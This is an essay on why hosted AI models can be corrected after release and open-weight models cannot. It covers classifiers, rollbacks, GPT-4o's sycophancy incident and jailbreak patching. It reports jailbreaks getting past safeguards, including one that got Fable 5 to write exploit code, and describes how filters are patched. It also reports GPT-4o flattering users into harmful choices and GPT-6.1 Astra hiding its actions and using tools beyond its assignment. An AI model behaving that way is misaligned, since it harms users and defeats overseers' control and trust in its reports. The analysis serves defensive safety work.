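# Revoking and correcting AI models after release: the case for hosted access over published weights

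## What a developer can change in a hosted model

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. Some keep the model on computers they control and let people use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. These are called hosted models, and they include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. This choice largely determines who can change a model once people are using it. A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a hosted model, tighten a filter, ban a user or switch the model off, but can do almost none of this to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

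A hosting company keeps a model's weights to itself instead of offering them for download. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which on the right computer can write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Publishing the weights gives people both, while hosting lets them use the tool without holding the file.

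The benefits of open weights and the developer's loss of control come from the same source. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed five distinguishing properties of open models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to take access back, and its inability to monitor use. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, but for the same reason the developer cannot see how the hospital, or a fraudster with the same file, uses the model.

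### The path of a single request

Suppose someone types a question about a virus into an app built on a hosted model. The question passes through several stages before an answer comes back, and the model's developer can intervene at each.

Each request to a hosted model is tied to an account. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company sorts requests by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. The customer can also attach a stable code for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the customer's other users. If that code is missing, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation over suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI currently cannot unblock an individual code.

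Next the service puts a system prompt in front of the user's question. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper from the Columbia Convening on Openness, describes system prompts as text added to the user's own that gives the model explicit rules about content. Shevlane gives an early example built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The app's maker writes a few sample questions and answers about mathematics, adds a question about the 1996 US presidential election with the reply that the app only handles mathematics, and puts the user's question at the end. The model may then continue the pattern. Changing a system prompt is one of the easiest corrections to make, because the developer only has to edit a paragraph of text and doesn't retrain the model. It is also a weak correction, because nothing forces the model to follow the pattern.

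A developer can screen requests with a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026. The classifiers read whatever the model reads, including files and web search results, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that content they never typed can trigger a block. A blocked question about a virus goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

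The developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Fable 5 was released with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Over several weeks, Anthropic loosened this safeguard by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, generating new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches in the company's own tests. Anthropic says it started with a strict filter because perfecting it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the ability to correct the filter later had already affected the decision about when to release.

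The developer also controls which version of a hosted model users get and which safeguards apply to them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted cyberdefenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests when they come from accounts the company rates as higher risk. A developer can also restore an earlier version under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

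The developer runs a separate check on the model's reply. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through. OpenAI can withhold a reply to a suspect user while it runs further checks, and if the reply fails them, the user sees none of it.

Finally, the service keeps a log. Anthropic stores all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that look harmless one by one. Without a log to help it decide, a developer would often not know whom to ban or which filter to repair. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US government on open weights, wrote that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. OpenAI had a commercial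 interest in saying so, but a developer cannot detect misuse in traffic that never reaches it. This does not establish how much the hackers lost by being cut off.

### Five kinds of correction

The fullest list of these powers is in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper borrows from how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and sorts a developer's options after release into five kinds. The right-hand column below matches each kind to the path of a request.

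| Kind of correction | What it includes | Where it mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups; admitting only approved ones | Account check |
| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, on the number of users or applications | Account check and the interface around the model |
| Capability restrictions | Shorter working memory, forced session resets, no fine-tuning (further training by the user), filtered outputs, training against a dangerous skill, limits on autonomy | Classifiers and model version |
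| Use restrictions | Bans on high-stakes uses, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools such as web browsing | Terms of use, account check, model version |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it | The whole service |

A developer can combine these controls to suit the threat. Output filters suit dangerous biological designs, where a single answer may be enough to do harm. Frequency limits make more sense against mass-produced misinformation, where volume is most of the problem. A list of approved users lets the developer cut off the general public while still serving, for example, an emergency service that depends on the model.

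O'Brien and colleagues list the removal of dangerous capabilities through further training among the changes a developer can make, but they concede in a note that one of the main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the underlying ability in place. Much of what is called removing a capability is therefore closer to teaching the model to decline, and a user may still find a jailbreak, a way of getting help that the safeguards are meant to block. The paper is good evidence that developers have these powers but much weaker evidence that the powers work, because it is a plan for handling catastrophes and its three extended scenarios are invented.

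The paper opens by limiting its toolkit to models whose developer, or another party upstream, controls access. For models such as BLOOM or Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download, the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". "Largely" seems right, because a law-abiding company may well honour a use restriction in a downloadable model's licence, though Kapoor and colleagues note that malicious users find such terms easy to ignore. A developer cannot enforce a cap on prompts per hour when the model runs on somebody else's machine. The same problem affects some hosted models, because a business partner may hold the weights or a thief may take them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to bind partners by contract to carry out corrections.

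### Detecting, deciding and deploying

A correction is worth more the sooner it comes. The delay is the time it takes to detect a fault, decide what to do, and deploy the change.

Developers can detect problems through automatic monitoring, repeated testing of the released model, or reports from outside researchers, users or newspapers. The main difficulty is setting the thresholds for alarms. If alarms go off too easily, staff start to ignore them, but if the thresholds are high, a patient attacker can space out actions so that no single one triggers an alarm.

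The decision to restrict or shut down a hosted model depends partly on who has the authority to make it. O'Brien and colleagues describe an analyst who raises a case with the head of a security team, who then takes it to the company's chief information security officer. They also cite the cord on Toyota's production line that any worker may pull to stop it. Some decisions have to be automatic, because a filter must catch the design of a pathogen before the text leaves the server. Banning the user afterwards does not get the text back. As an example of how fast automated systems can fail, O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2012 software glitch that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Developers also have reasons not to act quickly, since a shutdown breaks the products that customers have built on the model and may send those customers to a less careful competitor.

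When a hosted model causes harm, the developer can contain it, for instance by disabling an account or closing the service. Remediation, which means fixing the cause, may require retraining the model and then testing that the repair has broken nothing else.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over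 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

In this case, outsiders detected the problem and a government forced the decision. The containment was quick but very crude, a total shutdown instead of the user restriction the order had asked for. Service was restored 19 days after the suspension. The technical repair needed at most that long, since the period also included talks with the government. The change reached Anthropic's own platforms first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

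### How the idea developed

In 2019 OpenAI worried that GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, would be used for things like phishing emails. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, releasing the full weights after it found no significant misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI time to learn before each step, but it could not withdraw weights it had already published. A year later it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open-source model that turns out to have harmful applications.

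Shevlane developed this practice into a theory called structured access. The developer controls how people use the system and prevents them from modifying or reproducing it to escape those controls. The argument for hosting is that withholding some information about a model cannot separate good uses from bad ones. People with too little information cannot run the model at all, and those with enough can use it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while the rest could not run it at all. Recipients also pass information on to others, and the developer cannot later take it back.

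One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the servers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a fair point about what "democratisation" means, but it defends hosting only if that outside governance exists, because otherwise the company alone decides how the technology is used.

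Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. Here, "hosted" covers both the third and fourth levels. Each step towards fully open makes outside scrutiny easier and control harder. A leak can also move a model from one level to another. The image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to be a hosted service first, but its weights leaked after 12 days. *Beyond Release* (2025) added that who can use a system in practice also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. By 2026 the case for hosting had become much more categorical. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that publishing the weights of the most capable models forfeits every safety control a developer has after release, and they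 list the powers to monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire.

### The thesis as three claims

The strongest version of the thesis is that the ability to correct a model after release is the main reason to prefer hosting. It combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

1. Hosting makes correction possible, and publishing the weights mostly rules it out.
2. The corrections work.
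3. The ability to make them is worth more than the other benefits of hosting, and more than what open weights offer.

Whether a developer can correct or revoke a hosted model depends mainly on how the system is built. Each request goes through servers the developer controls, which is considerable support for the claim that it can. It is less clear how much a developer can still do after publishing a model's weights, or what happens when copies of a hosted model leak.

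Whether a correction works has to be judged case by case. Kapoor and colleagues write that the developer of a closed model can "in theory" restrict or block access in response to malicious use. The qualification is apt, because a correction may come too late, miss some users, or push them to another model with much the same capability.

The claim about the value of being able to correct models is the hardest to establish because it depends on a comparison. Hosting also brings in money and spares users the cost of hardware. OpenAI gave these as its first two reasons in 2020, ahead of responding to misuse. Open weights allow private use, reproducible research and competition among suppliers. Someone could consistently accept that hosted models can be corrected, and that the corrections work rather well, but still think this matters less than who decides what a model may do.

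## Rolling back an update: the GPT-4o case of April 2025

A rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model. It looks like one of the safer corrections a hosting company can make, because people have already used that version and the company knows roughly how it behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and then published an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

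### How a provider returns to an earlier version

The name users see, such as GPT-4o, can refer to different versions over time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update involved new training and so produced new weights. A company that stores the old weights, system prompt and filter settings can return to an earlier version.

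A server can only answer with weights it holds in memory, so switching versions requires loading the old weights as well as pointing the label at a different file. Engineers typically load them onto some of the servers, send those servers a small share of the requests, and watch for errors and slow replies as they raise the share until no request reaches the faulty version. Companies launch updates in much the same way. Rushing a rollback risks an outage, or incompatibility between the old weights and the newer software around them. OpenAI took about 24 hours to complete its rollback, and explained that it was keeping the service stable and trying not to introduce new problems.

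The rollback reached every user because all ChatGPT conversations ran through OpenAI's own service. The same central control had also spread the fault, by letting OpenAI replace the default model for ChatGPT's users in about a day. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it considered the change subtle.

### Five days in April

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

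Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT about a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the user, recommended putting $30,000 into it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger to a user who feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. These are anecdotes, some from people deliberately testing the model, so they show what the update could produce but not how often it did so.

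OpenAI's account gives the day of each step, from which one can work out the delays to within half a day or so.

| Event | Day | Time since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins | Thursday, April 24 | – |
| Rollout is complete | Friday, April 25 | About 1 day |
| OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving | Sunday, April 27 | About 3 days |
| OpenAI changes the system prompt | Late Sunday night | About 3½ days |
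| Rollback begins | Monday, April 28 | About 4 days |
| Rollback is complete | Tuesday, April 29 | About 5 days |

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, counting from when the first users received the update, or two from the end of the rollout. It then made a first repair within hours and started the rollback the next day. More than half of the five days was therefore spent finding out that something was wrong. A faster way to switch versions could have shortened the episode by a day at most, whereas a test that caught the flattery before launch would have prevented it.

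Five days is quick for a fault that nobody at OpenAI had been specifically testing for, but it is a long time for users to be exposed to it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. It did not estimate how many of them talked to the faulty version, but the number must have been very large because GPT‑4o was the default model.

The crudeness of the flattery also helped people detect it quickly. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, remarked at the time that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. Users could post screenshots of the model praising excrement on a stick. If a model tilted its advice only slightly towards what each user wanted to hear, there might be no obvious screenshot to post, and the company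 could not roll back the fault until it noticed it.

### The thumbs-up signal

To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. What the model learns depends partly on how much each signal counts.

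The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement, and they press the button right after reading a reply, before they learn whether the advice was good.

An invented example shows how a sensible signal can tip the balance. Suppose the original reward signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If only the original signal counts, training favours the frank reply. Now let the original signal count for 70% of the score and the thumbs for 30%:

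- frank reply: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- flattering reply: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training now slightly favours flattery, even though the original signal still scores frankness higher and has more than twice the weight of the new one. Repeated over many responses, a small bias like this can change how a model behaves.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how ChatGPT used memory (what it retains about a user from earlier conversations) and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called its explanation an early assessment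 and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is the most likely cause but has not been proven to be.

### Why the tests passed

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could stop a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

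OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. People in the test seemed to like the new model. That was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test, and testing more users would only have increased the statistical confidence in a misleading result.

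In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against favourable numbers from nearly every other check. It decided to launch the model and later said that this was the wrong decision.

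OpenAI could have known that the update might be sycophantic. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But it did not use any measurement of sycophancy in deciding to launch.

### The quick repair and the full one

On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. Willison suspected the change included deleting a line that told the model to match the user's vibe, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

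From Sunday night until the rollback reached them, users were talking to a model that still had its trained tendency to flatter, with a new prompt meant to restrain it. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users shortly after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to steer something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. Her view fits with OpenAI's decision to proceed to a full rollback on Monday, even though the prompt change had already dealt with much of the problem.

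The rollback took the faulty weights out of service and undid every other change in the update. OpenAI had trained the changes to feedback, memory and data into a single model, so it could not keep the fresher data and remove only the flattery. Some users had also enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality, which Jang said they found useful for brainstorming. Users showed similar attachment when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o.

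The rollback also did not fix the training method. OpenAI still had to work out how to learn from users' reactions without teaching the next model to flatter them. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and let volunteers try some updates before release. The prompt change took hours and the rollback took a day, but OpenAI was still working on the training problem when it published its longer account on May 2, a week after the rollout.

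### What the rollback left behind

Restoring the old version did nothing about the replies users had already read, so it did not help anyone who had quit a job, put money into a bad idea or stopped eating properly on ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not treated this use as a priority. In its two accounts of the incident, OpenAI did not mention contacting users who had received dangerous replies, though a company that stores conversations could in principle search for such replies.

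Some of the fault can also persist in old conversations after a rollback, because a chatbot produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. If a user returned to a chat from that weekend, the restored model would receive the earlier flattery in its input and might keep flattering the user. How often this happened is unknown.

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced" behaviour, but neither account gives a sycophancy score for that version or the one withdrawn. A rough comparison was possible, since VentureBeat reported at the time that a developer, Tim Duffy, had already built a test called syco-bench to compare models. Without scores, there is good evidence that OpenAI removed the April update, but only the company's word on how much this reduced sycophancy. A rollback can at best return users to the earlier level of sycophancy, and OpenAI's discussions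 of the risk before April suggest that this level was not zero.

### Grok's faulty instructions

Ten weeks later, in July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to correct its chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X. Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI attributed the fault entirely to an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which made Grok take its tone from other people's posts, including extremist ones.

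Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the timing from a statement by the Grok team. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around Grok brought the old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on July 8. The team had noticed bad responses that morning, at least three hours earlier. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and began publishing the new system prompt.

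Sixteen hours is much less than five days, but Grok's fault was easier to see. Its worst output appeared in public and was plainly unacceptable, whereas ChatGPT had flattered people mostly in private conversations, and many of them liked it. If a bad instruction causes a fault, the developer can remove the cause by deleting the instruction, without changing the weights. GPT-4o's tendency to flatter was in the weights, so new instructions could counter it but not remove it.

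xAI's explanation deserves some caution all the same. A company has an obvious interest in blaming a stray line of text instead of its model. Even if the line did set off the behaviour, Grok's weights allowed it to produce extremist posts when instructions and context pointed that way, and deleting the line did not change this. Another faulty prompt, or a determined user, might bring out the same behaviour.

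### Does an easy correction make for careless launches?

A company that can fix a model later, by whatever means, has less reason to test it thoroughly first. The GPT-4o case seems to fit this worry, since OpenAI launched the update despite its experts' doubts.

Suppose an update has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, which would do harm *h* each day for *d* days until someone corrects it. The expected harm is *p × h × d*. If more testing would catch the fault, delaying the launch is worthwhile whenever the expected harm exceeds the loss from the delay. *d* might be 5 for a hosted model, as it was for GPT-4o, and 365 for a model that nobody can recall. The company with the hosted model could then tolerate a fault 73 times as likely, or 73 times as harmful per day, before a delay became worthwhile.

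A lower standard of testing can be reasonable if most faults are mild and the company corrects them quickly, because early release may then do users more good than harm. Some problems also show up only in use. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes of tone or style. But the case for early release depends on harm building up evenly and stopping when the correction arrives, so it fails when a reply leads someone to a disastrous decision on the first day. It also fails when the company counts its own losses, such as bad publicity, but not those of its users.

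OpenAI's handling of its first modern open-weight model gives the objection some support. In the summer of 2025, a few months after the rollback, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the model's release over safety. He said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. By contrast, OpenAI had released the April update, which it could undo, despite its testers' doubts. The comparison is loose, because a new model calls for more care than a change of personality. OpenAI also never said that being able to roll back the update had influenced its decision to release it. It cited users' positive reactions in the test, which would have misled a company without a rollback just as badly.

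OpenAI's next step counts against the objection. In its May 2025 account, it committed to treating hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The promise was easy to make during a public embarrassment, and it would be properly tested only when keeping it meant holding back a product that was otherwise ready.

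On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at carrying out tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model concealed what it had and had not done during a task, and it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026)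 quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that OpenAI wanted model development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

This case closely resembles the one in April 2025. OpenAI again had a hosted model that was better by several measures but faulty in its behaviour, and could have released it and rolled it back if necessary. This time OpenAI had tests aimed at the fault and acted on the results. Deception had not normally been enough to block a launch in early 2025, but it helped to block this one.

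Withholding the model may not have been very expensive, however, because OpenAI's customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale only since September 3. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), 50 days after the cancellation and between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. It is harder to say what OpenAI would do if the delay were a year, or if a competitor were about to overtake it. OpenAI also set the standard itself and judged whether the model met it.

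The two models could also do different kinds of damage. GPT-4o mostly produced text, which a user could ignore, but GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to act on a user's behalf in other companies' software, where it might send a message or delete a file before anyone noticed. Restoring GPT-6 Astra the next day would not recover the file, and a model that misreports its actions makes it harder to find out which files are missing.

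## Patching jailbreaks

A rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault, and with jailbreaks a developer rarely has one. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks in every system it had attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The developer therefore has to patch the current model or its filters while people are using them, and do it again when somebody finds the next jailbreak.

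### From report to repair

One sign of a new jailbreak is a user who repeatedly sets off the filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) proposes investigating such users and updating the filters if the users have found a gap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for jailbreaks automatically, and it planned to continue after launch. Outside researchers find other jailbreaks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls on developers to provide effective channels for reporting them.

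The developer's staff then reproduce the attack, partly to find out which safeguard failed. Anthropic once paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers, and one of them seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on everything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced this to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had already caught the attack. Staff also need to know how much information the attack extracts. Anthropic's researchers have a model list the details a properly useful answer would contain, then count how many appear in the jailbroken answer.

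A single example gives a classifier little to learn from, so the developer next has a language model write many similar attacks about other forbidden subjects. It then retrains the classifier on these attacks mixed with harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. If an attack reveals a gap in the list, staff can rewrite a rule, much as they did to loosen Fable 5's biology filter. The developer can also retrain the main model to refuse, but that takes more work and may change the model's behaviour in other areas.

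Before release, the developer checks how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A conference talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, describes a simple safeguard in which a retrained classifier goes live only if it still catches attacks and its false alarms stay within a fixed limit. The developer can also run the classifier on live traffic for a while without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked.

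Deploying a patch can still go wrong. In 2026 the UK institute found a jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that the institute could not confirm whether the final version worked, because the version it was given to test had a configuration problem. The fix therefore had no confirmation from outside the company. After a patch is live, the old attack can still be used to test later models. OpenAI ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against its next major model to make sure they no longer worked, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

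### What a filter can learn from one example

In 2024, attackers publicly broke some of the best new defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rapid Response* that developers might do better to repair a broken defence quickly than to keep looking for an unbreakable one. They built a test of how well such repairs could work.

They tested six known kinds of jailbreak on three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones, with a filter in front of each model to screen incoming requests. They adapted the defence using a few successful attacks of each kind, then attacked again. Some of the new attacks had the same form as the examples, and others were altered to represent what an attacker might try after the first version stopped working.

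Of the five repair methods compared, retraining the filter worked best. For each kind of jailbreak, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the observed attack, and the filter trained on these and on harmless requests. With a single observed example of each kind, retraining cut the success rate of attacks of the same form by 99.6% on average, and that of altered attacks by 93.6%.

The imitations accounted for much of this. A filter retrained without them let through 12% of attacks of both sorts combined, compared with about 1.3% for one retrained with the full set. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently.

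The experiment also shows the advantage of patching a class of attacks rather than one prompt. In another of the five methods, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks. After one example, these patterns cut the success of same-form attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the retrained filter once the attacks changed. An attacker can get round a block on particular wording by rewording the request. If a filter has learned what a family of attacks has in common, the attacker has to find a different family, which is harder.

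The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues cautioned that their test may slightly understate the increase, because the harmless requests used to train and test the filter came from the same collection of chats.

These are good results for the retraining step, but they leave most of the cycle untested. The researchers gave the defence its examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how long a developer would take to notice a new attack. They also designed the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers would look for weak points in the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that people who knew how the repair worked might design attacks around it.

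### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell a good answer from a bad one, so an attack that worked only on the occasional question would be much less useful.

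Anthropic's system used one classifier to check questions and another to score answers as the model wrote them. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but on a service with a million harmless requests a day, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily.

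Human attackers were a harder test than machine-written prompts. The bounty programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get an early prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not have sold it.

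Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. Some 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demonstration shows roughly how long a good filter lasts without patches. The test was unusually harsh in one respect, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. But Anthropic counted only the worst failures. Willison was disappointed that the earlier bounty had rewarded only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of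 the questions would also expose a worrying gap. His objection is stronger for hacking than for chemical weapons, because a single working piece of attack code can do damage. The jailbreak that preceded the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was a narrow one of this kind.

### Redesigning the filter

Further attacks showed that the 2025 design had a structural weakness because it judged an answer without looking at the question. Anthropic could have kept retraining the classifiers on each new attack that exploited this, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This is more truly a patch for a class of attacks than retraining on imitations is, because it gives the classifier information it previously lacked.

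The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it and passed on only the suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal activity. The model already produces that activity when it writes an answer, so the probe adds almost no compute.

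Paid attackers tried to break each design. In the table, an attack is a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
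| One classifier for both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest gain. Anthropic puts the final system's computing overhead at about 1%, so a company has much less reason to leave it off to save money.

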